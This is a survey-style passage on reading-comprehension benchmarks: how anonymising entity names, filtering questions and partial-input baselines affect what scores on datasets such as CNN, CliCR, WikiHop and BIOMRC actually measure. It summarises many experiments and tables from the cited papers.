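ReCoRD became one of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) lists the five systems with the best overall SuperGLUE results. These systems scored between 94.2 and 96.4 on ReCoRD, above the human score of 91.7. Programs had gone from half the human score to several points above it in less than five years.

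The human score may be too low. Declerck and colleagues suggest that the workers' pay, which averaged $3.60 an hour, could be one reason for their mistakes. They also point out that a program can pick up accidental patterns that the training and test questions share, while a person who has not studied the training questions cannot.

The names are another possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that when people answered wrongly, they had usually narrowed the choice to a few candidates. In many cases two of these fitted equally well "unless human has the specific background knowledge". A large pretrained model may have that knowledge, or its training data may include the article that the question comes from. It could then outscore people on the questions that the passage alone doesn't settle. The published scores don't distinguish this advantage from better reading.

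### Questions written by people

*NewsQA* also used CNN articles with the names left in, but crowd workers wrote its 119,633 items as ordinary questions. They saw only an article's headline and bullet points, which was meant to make them ask what they were curious about instead of rewording sentences they had just read. Other workers then read the whole article and highlighted the answer, or marked the question as having none. The reader gets no list of candidate answers, and the answer can be a date or a whole clause as well as a name.

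People scored 0.694 on F1, and the best model scored about 0.2 less. The human score is low partly because F1 penalises small differences in wording. Someone who highlights "in 1996" when the expected answer is "1996" gets only half the credit.

In a sample of 1,000 *NewsQA* questions, 20.7 percent required the reader to combine several sentences, compared with 2 percent in Chen and colleagues' sample from the cloze version of the same news. Some of this difference arises because *NewsQA* counted a question that fitted two categories under the harder one, while Chen and colleagues used the earlier one on their list. SQuAD, a benchmark of questions on Wikipedia passages, allows a more direct comparison. A simple program that picks the sentence sharing the most informative words with the question was right 79.4 percent of the time on SQuAD and 35.4 percent on *NewsQA*.

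Names also affect which questions have an answer. One worker asked whose mother was moving to the White House. The article says that Barack Obama's mother-in-law would join the family there, but never mentions Michelle Obama. *NewsQA* lists the question as one that the article doesn't give enough information to answer. Most readers would still answer it at once, because they know the name of Obama's wife.

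### Chinese cloze tests and a disputed citation

The first Chinese cloze datasets also kept the names. In *Consensus Attention-based Neural Networks for Chinese Reading Comprehension*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2016) collected about 60,000 articles from the People's Daily newspaper and removed a noun, either a name or an ordinary word, from one sentence of each passage. The noun had to occur at least twice in the article, so it still appeared elsewhere.

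They trained readers on these questions and tested them on both news and children's fairy tales. The animals and invented characters in the tales were meant to stop programs from using world knowledge or clues about gender from the news. For one of the two fairy-tale tests, people removed questions that a fixed phrase gave away. The Attention Sum Reader scored 67.2 percent on news, 40.9 percent on the automatically made fairy-tale questions and 33.1 percent on the ones people had checked. World knowledge may explain part of the first drop, but the change from newspaper prose to stories may also contribute. The second drop is easier to interpret because both sets come from fairy tales.

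*Dataset for the First Evaluation on Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a later, larger dataset made for a 2017 competition. All of its text came from children's reading material, and people selected test questions that they thought would be hard for a language model. The Attention Sum Reader answered 77.7 percent of them correctly, and 49.0 percent of a second set in which people had written ordinary questions instead of leaving blanks. Cui and colleagues had trained it on about 354,000 cloze questions and then tuned it on only 2,000 ordinary ones, so part of its skill was probably specific to the cloze format.

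Both papers justify keeping the names by saying that Chen and colleagues showed anonymisation to be less useful than expected. Chen and colleagues did not test this, because they ran their programs only on the anonymised text. They objected to the markers' side effects but found the argument for using markers convincing. The 2017 paper also argues, more convincingly, that people rely on world knowledge when they read, so a test without it is unlike real reading. Bajgar and colleagues likewise prefer a model that uses all the information it has.

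### What filtering removes and what markers remove

When entity markers are permuted, a program that sees only the question can do no better than chance, whatever it has learned in training. Filtering doesn't guarantee this. Onishi and colleagues filtered questions to lower the scores of a model that counts sequences of up to five words and a rule based on surnames, but a model that has learned more about the people in the news could still answer many of the remaining questions without the passage. ReCoRD's first filter similarly depended on a single reading model from 2018, removing the questions that model answered correctly. When the same model was retrained from scratch on the remaining questions, it gave the exact answer to 39.8 percent of a test set made up entirely of questions it had once missed.

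However, filtering can remove shortcuts that use the passage, which entity markers cannot do. Picking the most frequent entity in the passage scores 33.2 percent on CNN, about eight times chance, but the equivalent rule barely beats guessing on the filtered Who-did-What questions.

Filtering also removes fair questions, since a simple program may get some right just because they are easy. Recognising a paraphrase is part of reading, for example, but ReCoRD has very few questions that test it. Declerck and colleagues warn of a similar effect when people write questions to defeat a particular model, since the test may overemphasise rare cases. Replacing names with markers keeps the same mix of questions but makes some of them unanswerable.

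A designer can use both methods. The Stanford Reader scored 64 percent on Who-did-What questions with markers in place of names, after the filter had lowered the accuracy of all four rules to about 32 percent. Neither knowledge about the people nor any one of those rules can explain the 32-point difference.

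## The same questions with and without names: clinical, biomedical and multi-document tests

Comparing CNN with Who-did-What cannot show what names contribute to a score, because the designers of the two benchmarks also made and filtered the questions differently. A better test gives readers the same questions with names and then with entity markers. Hill and colleagues did this for the Children's Book Test, where markers lowered every score. Scores should fall whenever a reader answers some questions using prior knowledge of the names, but in several later experiments they rose when researchers removed the names.

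### Three versions of the same case reports

For *CliCR*, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) made about 100,000 cloze questions from nearly 12,000 articles in BMJ Case Reports, where doctors describe rare diseases and unusual patients. Each article has "learning points" that sum up its lessons, much as CNN's bullet points sum up the news. They made each question by removing a medical entity (a problem, treatment or test) from one learning point. For example, the answer to "Patients with ADHD have higher incidence of X" is "enuresis". A report might use the word "bedwetting" instead, so the scoring also accepts synonyms from a medical database.

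The reports average 1,466 tokens, nearly twice the length of a CNN article. Only 59 percent of them contain the answer word for word, so any system that picks its answer from the report will score well below 100 percent.

Šuster and Daelemans prepared the reports in three ways. One version marks each entity and treats it as a single token, so that "renal failure" counts as one word. Another replaces the marked entities with codes. The third is plain text with nothing marked, although the reader still has to choose from the entities in the report. They scored answers by exact match and by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words:

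| Method | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram language model, question only | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Most frequent entity | 8.5 | 12.6 |
| Entity whose surroundings best resemble the question | 20.8 | 29.4 |
| Stanford Reader, original terms | 6.1 | 11.4 |
| Stanford Reader, codes | 19.6 | 27.2 |
| Gated-Attention Reader, original terms | 22.2 | 30.2 |
| Gated-Attention Reader, codes | 24.5 | 33.2 |
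| Gated-Attention Reader, nothing marked | 14.9 | 33.9 |

With the original terms, the Stanford Reader did worse than a rule that counts mentions. Replacing the terms with codes more than tripled its exact-match score. The questions are also hard for people, and a medical expert matched the expected answer only 35 percent of the time.

The language model's score of 2.1 percent helps explain why codes did so little harm. Although the model had trained on the same kind of text, it could rarely guess a term from the question alone, so the codes removed little useful outside knowledge.

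### Why markers made the task easier

The Stanford Reader learns a separate vector for every possible answer. The case reports contain 591,960 different entities, and the questions have 56,093 different answers, with fewer than two questions for each answer. The network therefore has almost no examples to learn a vector for "enuresis" from. Replacing names with codes reduces the possible answers to several hundred, and each one is then correct often enough for the network to learn its vector. Šuster and Daelemans suggest that this explains the improvement. It also fits the much smaller gain of the Gated-Attention Reader, which adds up attention at positions in the passage and needs no answer vectors.

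In the plain-text version, which doesn't mark entities, the Gated-Attention Reader's exact-match score fell by 7.3 points, but its F1 rose by 3.7. The model adds up the attention on every word of a candidate answer, which favours long candidates. Its answers averaged 3.7 words, compared with about 2.4 in the other versions. Where the expected answer was "chest CT", for example, it gave "interval CT scans of the chest". It was probably finding the right part of the report about as often as before, but losing exact matches because it chose longer phrases.

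Wang and colleagues found an even larger effect on Who-did-What. The Stanford Reader answered 45.8 percent of the questions correctly with the names in place and 64.5 percent with markers, a difference of almost 19 points. They offer three explanations:

1. The network has far fewer answer vectors to learn.
2. A marker has no meaning of its own, which may make it easier for the network to keep what the text states separate from whom it is about.
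3. Markers show where the candidates occur and which mentions belong together.

Inserting the markers with software that recognises names, rather than by searching for matching strings, raised accuracy by about 2 points, which gives some support to the third explanation.

Wang and colleagues then built a network that gets some of these advantages while keeping the names in the text. A Who-did-What question has at most five candidates, so they attached five extra numbers to each word of the passage. At a mention of the second candidate, the second number is 1 and the others are 0. The network's answer comes from the matching five positions in its combined vector for the passage. It scored 64.4 percent, almost the same as the Stanford Reader's score with markers.

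This result makes the second explanation unnecessary, because the score was just as high when the names kept their meaning. It does not separate the other two, because the network had both a short list of answers and marks at every mention. *CliCR* tested the Stanford Reader on two versions of its data, both with the entities marked. Replacing the entities with codes still raised the exact-match score by 13.5 points, so the smaller answer vocabulary seems to matter by itself.

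The Stanford Reader came first on Who-did-What, but Onishi and colleagues replaced names with markers for that model and left them in for the Attention Sum and Gated-Attention Readers. With names, the Stanford Reader would have finished well below both.

These experiments can all measure only the difference G − L, where G is the points a reader gains because markers simplify the task and L is the points it loses because the names are gone. A rise of 19 points could mean that the names contributed nothing, or that they contributed 10 points while the simpler task added 29. A fall is more informative because G is at least zero, as long as the markers do not hinder the reader in some other way. A fall of 14 points then means that the names contributed at least 14.

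### Rules and networks on WikiHop and MedHop

A simple rule learns no answer vectors, so G should be close to zero and any change in the rule's score comes almost entirely from the missing names. In *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017) tested rules and neural networks on named and anonymised versions of two benchmarks.

Questions in WikiHop and MedHop are incomplete facts rather than sentences with a blank, but the reader still has to supply a missing entity. One WikiHop question asks which country the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai are in. One Wikipedia paragraph places the gardens in Mumbai, another places Mumbai in India, and a third mentions Iran, Pakistan and Somalia. The reader has to combine the first two and ignore the third. In MedHop, the reader has to choose which of up to nine drugs interacts with a given drug.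 One research abstract might connect the given drug to a protein, and another might connect that protein to the answer. WikiHop has 51,318 questions and MedHop has 2,508.

For the anonymised versions, Welbl and colleagues replaced each candidate answer with one of 100 markers, chosen anew for every question, as in "Mumbai is the most populous city in MASK7". They left all other names unchanged, so a reader that already knew where Mumbai is could still work out that MASK7 is India.

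| Method | WikiHop, names | WikiHop, markers | MedHop, names | MedHop, markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 11.5% | 12.2% | 13.9% | 14.1% |
| Most frequent candidate in the documents | 10.6% | 13.9% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Most common answer in training | 38.8% | 12.0% | 58.4% | 10.4% |
| Telltale documents | 36.7% | 7.4% | 44.9% | 15.2% |
| FastQA | 25.7% | 35.8% | 23.1% | 31.3% |
| Bidirectional Attention Flow | 42.9% | 54.5% | 47.8% | 33.7% |

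The rule in the third row picks whichever candidate was most often the right answer to that type of question in the training data. On MedHop it was right 58.4 percent of the time without using the abstracts or even the drug in the question. It works because some drugs interact with many more drugs than others. Aspirin interacts with 743 and isotretinoin with 34. With markers, the rule did no better than chance on either benchmark.

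The next rule chooses an answer based on which documents tend to accompany it. If the set includes the article on London, for example, the answer is likely to be the United Kingdom. This rule would have answered 74.6 percent of WikiHop's questions correctly before Welbl and colleagues filtered them. Filtering halved the rule's score but also reduced the training set from 527,773 questions to 43,738. Markers then eliminated the rest of its advantage without removing more questions. MedHop has only 1,620 training questions, too few to filter, so the researchers used only markers.

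The networks FastQA and Bidirectional Attention Flow both improved on WikiHop when markers replaced the names. Welbl and colleagues point out that a network has to find the exact beginning and end of an answer, which is easier when every candidate is a single token. Markers simplified MedHop less because each drug name was already a single token. The 14-point drop in Bidirectional Attention Flow's score on MedHop is therefore good evidence that it had been getting answers from the drug names. However, FastQA also gained about eight points on MedHop, which this account does not explain.

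MedHop scores are lower when markers replace names, but they are better evidence of reading. Bidirectional Attention Flow scored 10.6 points below the rule that picks the most common answer when the names were shown, and 23.3 points above it when they were replaced. *Explore, Propose, and Assemble* (2019) introduced a network that collects evidence from one document after another, and reports that it scored 60.3 percent on MedHop with names and 41.6 percent with markers. Although the network's score fell, its lead over the same rule grew from 1.9 points to 31.2.

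But markers can also make answers easier to find. When Welbl and colleagues supplied only the documents on the path to the answer, Bidirectional Attention Flow scored 86.4 percent on MedHop with names and 99.3 percent with markers. Those documents often mention only one candidate drug, so a network that had learned to recognise markers could pick it out without understanding anything about proteins or drugs.

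### One marker for "US" and "United States"

The rise on WikiHop has another cause besides shorter answers. *Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents with Graph Convolutional Networks* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2018) introduced Entity-GCN, a network that connects mentions of candidate answers when they appear in the same document or have the same wording. With names, "US" and "United States" look like different entities unless coreference software links them. Welbl and colleagues used Wikipedia's links to insert the markers, so both expressions received the same one. The markers therefore provided correct coreference information that the named text lacked.

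Cao, Fang and Tao (2019), in *BAG*, ran four networks on both versions of the same WikiHop questions:

| Network | Names | Markers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastQA | 38.5% | 48.3% | 9.8 |
| Bidirectional Attention Flow | 45.2% | 57.5% | 12.3 |
| Entity-GCN | 63.1% | 68.1% | 5.0 |
| BAG | 65.7% | 68.9% | 3.2 |

The two networks that connect mentions across documents gained least. They may have needed less help with coreference, since they already connect mentions with identical wording. Cao and colleagues suggest instead that their network lost useful information when it compared the question with markers. The first explanation implies a smaller G and the second a larger L, and the scores fit both.

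De Cao and colleagues also tested a version of Entity-GCN that could not use the words around the names. It could use the fact that "Stockholm" and "Sweden" occurred in the same document, but not the statement that one was the capital of the other. It still scored 59.2 percent with names, compared with 11.1 percent with markers. This 48-point difference exaggerates what the names contributed, because the network took its word vectors from a fixed table that had no entries for the markers. With markers, all the candidates therefore had the same representation.

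Chen and Durrett (2019) measured this more directly in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*. Their network saw only the question and the candidates, and it correctly answered 59.7 percent of the WikiHop questions with names left in. In one question about a man's employer, the only candidate that could employ anyone was a Mexican university. Replacing the names with markers would hide this clue too, although it relies on general knowledge that universities employ people rather than knowledge of who works at this one.

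Researchers still use the version with names. For example, *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) uses it instead of the anonymised one, so the large language models it studies may not have needed the documents to answer some questions correctly.

### Codes that stay the same for a whole dataset

*BIOMRC* (Stavropoulos, Pappas and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it matters that the markers replacing entity names keep changing. An earlier dataset, *BioRead* (Pappas, Androutsopoulos and Papageorgiou, 2018), had 16.4 million cloze questions made from biomedical articles by the method of the Children's Book Test. Many made little sense. Some came from lists of references, and the software that identified entities often mistook the word "to" for the country Togo. *BIOMRC* replaced them with about 812,000 cleaner questions, in which the passage is an article's abstract and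 the question is its title with one entity missing. It also excluded questions whose answer was the single most frequent entity in the abstract.

The networks never saw the original terms in either of the two versions. In one version, each entity had the same code throughout the dataset, so a network could learn facts about it. In the other, the numbering started again at entity0 for each question. Stavropoulos and colleagues trained four readers on 87,500 questions in each version and tested them on 6,250 more:

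| Reader | Same code everywhere | Codes reset for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Sum | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| Attention-over-Attention | 69.9% | 71.6% |
| SciBERT, adding up the mentions | 71.3% | 68.2% |
| SciBERT, taking the best mention | 80.0% | 79.1% |

If the networks had learned much about the entities behind the fixed codes, they should all have done better in the first column. Two did worse there, and the best reader's scores were nearly equal. Stavropoulos and colleagues found no strong evidence that their readers had learned facts about the entities.

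This does not mean that fixed codes are safe, because the models had little chance to learn about each code. There were 31,770 codes for 87,500 training questions with fewer than seven candidates each, so an average code was a candidate in about 18 questions. Most must have appeared in fewer, because a few common terms take up so many places. By contrast, a celebrity may appear in hundreds of newspaper articles. SciBERT, a model pretrained on scientific papers, was also limited because the researchers kept its pretrained weights fixed and trained only a small network on top.

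The reset codes may also have given the networks the same kind of hint as Chen and colleagues' renumbered CNN markers. In the example abstract that Stavropoulos and colleagues print, the entities are numbered in order of first appearance. If the whole dataset is numbered this way, a network could learn to prefer entity0, because the first entity is the right answer 37.6 percent of the time.

Stavropoulos and colleagues also gave people 30 questions with the original terms visible and 30 different ones with the terms hidden:

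| | Terms visible | Terms hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical experts | 85.0% | 61.7% |
| Non-experts | 81.7% | 55.6% |
| Attention Sum | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| Attention-over-Attention | 70.0% | 56.7% |
| SciBERT, adding up the mentions | 70.0% | 56.7% |
| SciBERT, taking the best mention | 90.0% | 60.0% |

People's accuracy fell by about 25 points when the terms were hidden, but much of that decline may have nothing to do with hiding them, because the second set of 30 questions was probably harder. The machines were given only codes in both sets, and their accuracy still fell by 13 to 30 points. On the much larger test set, the best reader's scores in the two versions had differed by less than one point. Using the same questions for both conditions, with different people in each, would have avoided the problem.

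### Terms that carry meaning

Šuster and Daelemans doubted whether anonymisation suits medical text, because medical terms carry more meaning than names. Unlike the name Oisin Tymon, which gives almost no information about what the person did or suffered, a word like "relapse" describes what happened to a patient, and a sentence may not make sense without it.

Anonymisation makes the example abstract from *BIOMRC* harder to follow. The question is "Attributes of brain metastases from X", and the answer is "breast and lung cancer". The software treated "patients" as an entity, so the abstract compares "68 breast and 62 @entity2 @entity1". Hiding "patients" serves no purpose, because no one could use special knowledge of the word to answer the question. On the Children's Book Test, markers lowered the best network's score by almost twice as many points on common nouns as on names, and most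 medical terms are common nouns.

Drug names are more like the names of people. In MedHop, Welbl and colleagues hid only the candidate drugs and left the proteins and the rest of the abstracts readable. A reader could still follow how one substance affects another, but could no longer tell which drug was aspirin. Hiding only the drug names seems a better model for medical tests than replacing everything that software tags as a medical entity. Its main weakness is that an expert may recognise the hidden drug from the protein it acts on.

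Both networks scored higher on *CliCR* when medical terms were hidden, but this doesn't show that hiding them is harmless, because the networks could make little use of the terms in the first place. Their word vectors came from biomedical text and covered only single words, so a term of several words that the researchers had joined into one token had no such vector. A reader that knew what "renal failure" means would lose more information when the term was hidden.

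A high score on coded text is also weak evidence that a reader has understood it. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019) replaced every word of SQuAD's passages and questions with a code for its part of speech and a number. "Appear" and "appeared" shared a code within a passage, but the numbers changed from one passage to the next. After training on this text, BERT-large still reached an F1 of 61.2 with a vocabulary of only 248 tokens.

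One question asks to whom the Virgin Mary appeared in Lourdes in 1858. The passage contains the same codes as the question for "Virgin", "Mary", "appeared" and "1858", with the three codes for Saint Bernadette Soubirous among them. The model chose those three codes as its answer. Nothing in the codes indicated that the question was about a religious vision, or even about people.

With the same treatment, the model scored far lower on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several Wikipedia paragraphs mixed with irrelevant ones. Its F1 was 16.8, but rose to 56.4 when Sugawara and colleagues removed the irrelevant paragraphs. Matching codes works best when few other parts of the text repeat them. The model also did much worse on multiple-choice tests, because it has nothing to match when an answer shares no words with the passage.

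## Tests in which the model sees only part of the input

Replacing names with markers keeps a model from using what it knows about the people in a passage, but doesn't show whether the model has to connect the passage with the question. Researchers test this with a partial-input baseline, a model that receives only the question or only the passage and so estimates p(a | q) or p(a | d) instead of p(a | d, q). If the baseline scores well, a model given both could reach many of the same answers without connecting them.

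### Question-only and passage-only readers

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran this check on several benchmarks whose creators had often not reported it. They altered only the data, not the design of the networks. For the passage-only test, they paired each passage with a random question but kept the original answer. For the question-only test, they replaced the passage with gibberish that contained the candidate answers at random positions. They kept the candidates because the Gated-Attention Reader, their main network for these tests, can only choose an answer that occurs in the passage. They trained it on the altered data so that it could learn any pattern that remained.

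| Test | Names | Random guess | Both parts | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | markers | about 4% | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Children's Book Test, names | kept | 10% | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | kept | 10% | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| Who-did-What | kept | 32% | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |

The reader's accuracy fell most on CNN, which Kaushik and Lipton judged the most carefully designed of the cloze tests they examined. They suggest that anonymisation could explain the drop, because it stops the reader from building up information about particular entities. The four tests differ in many other ways, but the WikiHop experiment by Welbl and colleagues supports this explanation. Their rule based on common training answers did no better than chance once markers were used.

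Even so, 25.6 percent is surprisingly high for CNN, because a question-only reader should score no more than about 4 percent when the markers are permuted. The gibberish may have leaked information. If it contained each candidate as often as the article did, the reader could still count mentions, and always choosing the most frequent entity gives the right answer to 33.2 percent of the test questions. Kaushik and Lipton don't specify how often each candidate occurred in the gibberish. The passage-only reader scored only about five points higher than always choosing the most frequent entity would, so it probably learned little beyond counting.

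On the Children's Book Test, the question-only reader got 50.6 percent of the names right, close to the 52.0 percent that people got without the story. On names, it beat every program Hill and colleagues had tried except their best memory network. Another memory network did slightly better without the passage than with it on verbs (55.7 versus 52.5 percent) and prepositions (56.9 versus 55.2 percent).

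Kaushik and Lipton also tested a third network on only the last sentence of the 20-sentence story. Its accuracy on names was 22.8 percent, against 22.6 percent with the whole story, and they concluded that only the last sentence is needed for comparable accuracy. But this network was very weak, and its accuracy on common nouns fell by almost seven points when it saw only the last sentence. The Gated-Attention Reader gained 24 points on names from having the story, so the third network probably did as well on names without the full story because it couldn't use a long passage.

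The Who-did-What result is more damaging to its benchmark. Onishi and colleagues had filtered the questions until four simple rules did little better than chance, yet a network that never saw the right question scored about 20 points above chance. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the network memorised attributes of particular people, and they think this justifies anonymising CNN. A network might learn, for example, that presidents are the answer more often than their spokesmen. The network they tested might also have combined cues that the filter had suppressed only one at a time.

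When Kaushik and Lipton trained on a larger, less strictly filtered set of questions, the question-only score rose from 41.8 to 50.0 percent, which is consistent with the suspicion about memorised people. Repeating the experiment with markers in place of the names would have tested this more directly, but they don't report doing so.

Besides names, a list of candidate answers can affect a question-only score. SQuAD keeps its names but has no such list, so the reader must find the exact words of the answer in the passage. A network given only the question reached an F1 of 4.0, compared with 79.1 when it also had the passage. Chen and Durrett turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test, with nine random entities from its paragraphs as wrong answers. A model that saw only the question and the options scored 68.0 percent, while two models that also had the paragraphs scored 68.8 and 70.0. Random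 options are easy to rule out, so a list with more plausible wrong answers would probably have given away less.

### Removing one feature at a time

A researcher can also keep both parts and remove something from them that a reader ought to need. The experiment that replaced SQuAD's words with codes was one of twelve such tests by Sugawara and colleagues. They applied them to ten datasets, none of them an anonymised cloze test. In five, the reader copies its answer from the passage, and the scores are F1. The other five are multiple-choice tests, where a random guess is right 50 percent of the time on MultiRC and 25 percent on the rest. These are BERT-large's scores in four of the tests:

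| Dataset | Original text | Sentences reordered | Words shuffled within sentences | All passage words shuffled | Words replaced by codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 77.4 | 72.2 | 53.0 | 29.8 | 39.0 |
| DuoRC | 58.4 | 56.1 | 35.9 | 25.4 | 18.6 |
| HotpotQA | 63.6 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 23.6 | 16.8 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 91.5 | 90.3 | 62.1 | 35.9 | 61.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 81.9 | 80.7 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 59.4 |
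| ARC | 52.7 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 29.2 |
| MCTest | 87.8 | 82.5 | 70.6 | 47.2 | 25.3 |
| MultiRC | 78.0 | 75.6 | 71.4 | 64.3 | 57.2 |
| RACE | 68.8 | 66.8 | 59.7 | 51.7 | 26.1 |
| SWAG | 85.4 | 85.4 | 80.3 | 78.6 | 25.5 |

The order of the sentences hardly mattered except on HotpotQA. (SWAG's passages have only one sentence, so they could not be reordered.) On average, the model kept 95 percent of its original score with the sentences reordered and 78.5 percent with the words shuffled within each sentence. Removing every personal and possessive pronoun from the passages lowered its score by less than 1 percent, so the questions seldom required the model to work out what a pronoun referred to. Removing logical words such as "not", "every" and "if" lowered its score by 1.3 percent.

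SQuAD 2.0 scores need a different baseline. About half the questions have no answer in the passage, so a model can score 50 by always giving "no answer". BERT-large did this when the researchers removed the questions.

Shuffling also disrupts word order less than the name suggests. To keep the right answer intact, Sugawara and colleagues cut the text of the first five datasets into segments as long as the answer and shuffled those. With a three-word answer, for example, the rest of the passage moved in groups of three words. On the other hand, part of each drop in score reflects unfamiliarity with the altered text, since BERT-large had trained on normal text in every test except the one with codes. After training on sentences with shuffled words, it scored 82.4 on SQuAD 1.1 instead of 62.1.

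Sugawara and colleagues tested whether people could still answer the altered questions, using 20 from SQuAD and 20 from RACE that the model had answered correctly in their original form. With all the words of the passage shuffled, people could find a reason for the right answer in 30 percent of the RACE questions, while the model answered 75 percent correctly. One passage describes a teacher who greets each student with praise and a high-five. The model still picked "He praises his students one by one" after the words were shuffled, although the researchers say a person could not have found the answer in the shuffled text. They think the model used patterns in the options that people don't notice.

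The same study's ordinary partial-input tests include MCTest, which uses invented characters rather than entity markers. BERT-large answered 32.5 percent of MCTest's questions correctly without the story, not far above the 25 percent expected by chance, and 61.6 percent without the question. Inventing the characters had mostly kept outside knowledge from helping, as MCTest's designers intended, but the model could often choose the right answer from the story and the four options alone.

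### Having a shortcut and using it

If even one model answers a question correctly with a feature of the input removed, the question doesn't require that feature. A reader with the complete input may still answer it in the intended way.

On Who-did-What, the reader given both the passage and the question got 67.0 percent of the questions right, and the passage-only reader got 52.2 percent. These scores don't determine how many questions both readers got right, but it must be at least 67.0 + 52.2 − 100 = 19.2 percent. The share that only the reader with both parts got right is therefore between 14.8 percent (67.0 − 52.2) and 47.8 percent (67.0 − 19.2). Even where both readers were right, the one that had the question may have used it.

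In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested what a model does when such a shortcut is available. They used natural language inference, in which a program has to decide whether a premise sentence supports a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. On a widely used dataset, a model given only the hypotheses was right 70 percent of the time, while one given both sentences was right 91 percent.

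They then rewrote premises so that the right answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she walks the ox in a lush green field, and in the new one the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that judged the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer and be wrong. The model given both sentences averaged 73 percent accuracy on 300 edited examples, so it was using the premise.

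Srikanth and Rudinger describe the model's accuracy as consistently above 70 percent, but it was only 42 percent when a premise that had left the matter open was changed to support the hypothesis. They conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which can raise the suspicion that a model ignores part of its input but cannot confirm it.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies a similar test to AI judges that look for the error in a record of another system's work. It moves one misleading cue and leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. For the Clarkson question, a researcher could add an irrelevant sentence that puts the word "producer" in front of a different marker, then check whether the reader's answer changes to that marker.

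### Shortcuts that need both parts

A low partial-input score doesn't show that a task requires understanding, because some shortcuts only work with the complete input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed an extreme case. They added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis, so that the pair gave away the answer:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
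|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | supports | neither | contradicts |
| C in the premise | contradicts | supports | neither |
| E in the premise | neither | contradicts | supports |

Each code word occurs with all three answers, so one code word alone gives no information about which answer is correct. In a version where the text consists only of code words, a model needs both sentences to do better than chance, and with both it can answer every question without any ability to process English.

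Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the same real dataset. Their hypothesis-only model was right 70.1 percent of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6 percent, solving 15 percent of the questions the model had missed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the added noun is "camera". Crying doesn't logically conflict with a camera, but the training data pairs premises about children smiling at cameras with hypotheses that they are crying.

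Phrase matching on CNN works in the same way. In the Clarkson question, the word "producer" reveals the answer only to a reader that has both the question and the article, so both partial-input tests would miss the shortcut. Chen and colleagues' classifier relied most heavily on such matches. The models' low scores on CNN in Kaushik and Lipton's experiment are therefore weak support for their favourable judgement of the dataset.

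The same applies to SQuAD, which they called unusually well designed because F1 on it fell to 4.0 without the passage and 14.8 without the question. When codes replaced the words, BERT-large needed both the passage and the question, but only to match the codes between them.

### Language models without the passage or the question

Kaushik and Lipton trained their networks on the altered data, so the scores reflected patterns in the benchmark. Researchers usually test a large language model without further training, by leaving part of the input out of the prompt. The result then also depends on what the model had already learned and on how it responds when something is obviously missing.

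Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models the answer options to exam-style questions but not the questions. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes used crude shortcuts, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or guessed the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one in meaning 83 percent of the time when the model answered correctly and 9 percent of the time when it answered incorrectly.

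Balepur and colleagues argue that success on partial input is not always a flaw, since working out a missing question takes skill. This is a reasonable defence of the models, but a weaker defence of a reading test, where a correct answer is supposed to be evidence that the model used the text. They also treat a model's written reasoning as only weak evidence of how it reached its answer. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, includes a version of this check in which a model answers from the options and guesses the question, and a model then judges whether the guess was close.

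Wei, Min and colleagues (2026), in *EpiQAL*, withheld the passage instead. Their benchmark asks about research articles on tropical diseases, and an answer counts only if the model selects exactly the right options. These are the average scores of 14 models, many of them small or from earlier generations:

| Type of question | With the article | Question and options only |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in the article | 78% | 12% |
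| Inference from several findings | 53% | 37% |
| Conclusions, with the article's discussion section removed | 50% | 24% |

The fall to 12 percent doesn't by itself show that the factual questions require the article, because the models could decline to answer. The prompt had told them that a question might have no correct option. Picking one option at random would score about 31 percent on the factual questions, but several capable models scored almost zero. When Wei and colleagues supplied the wrong article to four of the models, 82 to 100 percent of the answers to the factual and conclusion questions were empty. A score near zero can therefore mean that a model declined to guess, so it doesn't show what the model would have answered if forced to choose.

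On the inference questions, the article sometimes made little difference. In a separate run, GPT-5-mini scored 50.2 percent with the right article, 47.7 with none and 45.4 with the wrong one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 73.4, 53.8 and 26.4 percent in the same conditions, so it was clearly using the article it was given. Wei and colleagues can't tell whether the answers without an article came from knowledge of the subject, clues in the options or both. They also made new questions from 96 articles published in March 2026, after all but one of the models had been released, and the models ranked in nearly the same order. Memorised articles probably don't explain which models did best, but general knowledge of tropical diseases still could, because it would help as much with a new article as with an old one.

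## Real names swapped for others, and news about invented people

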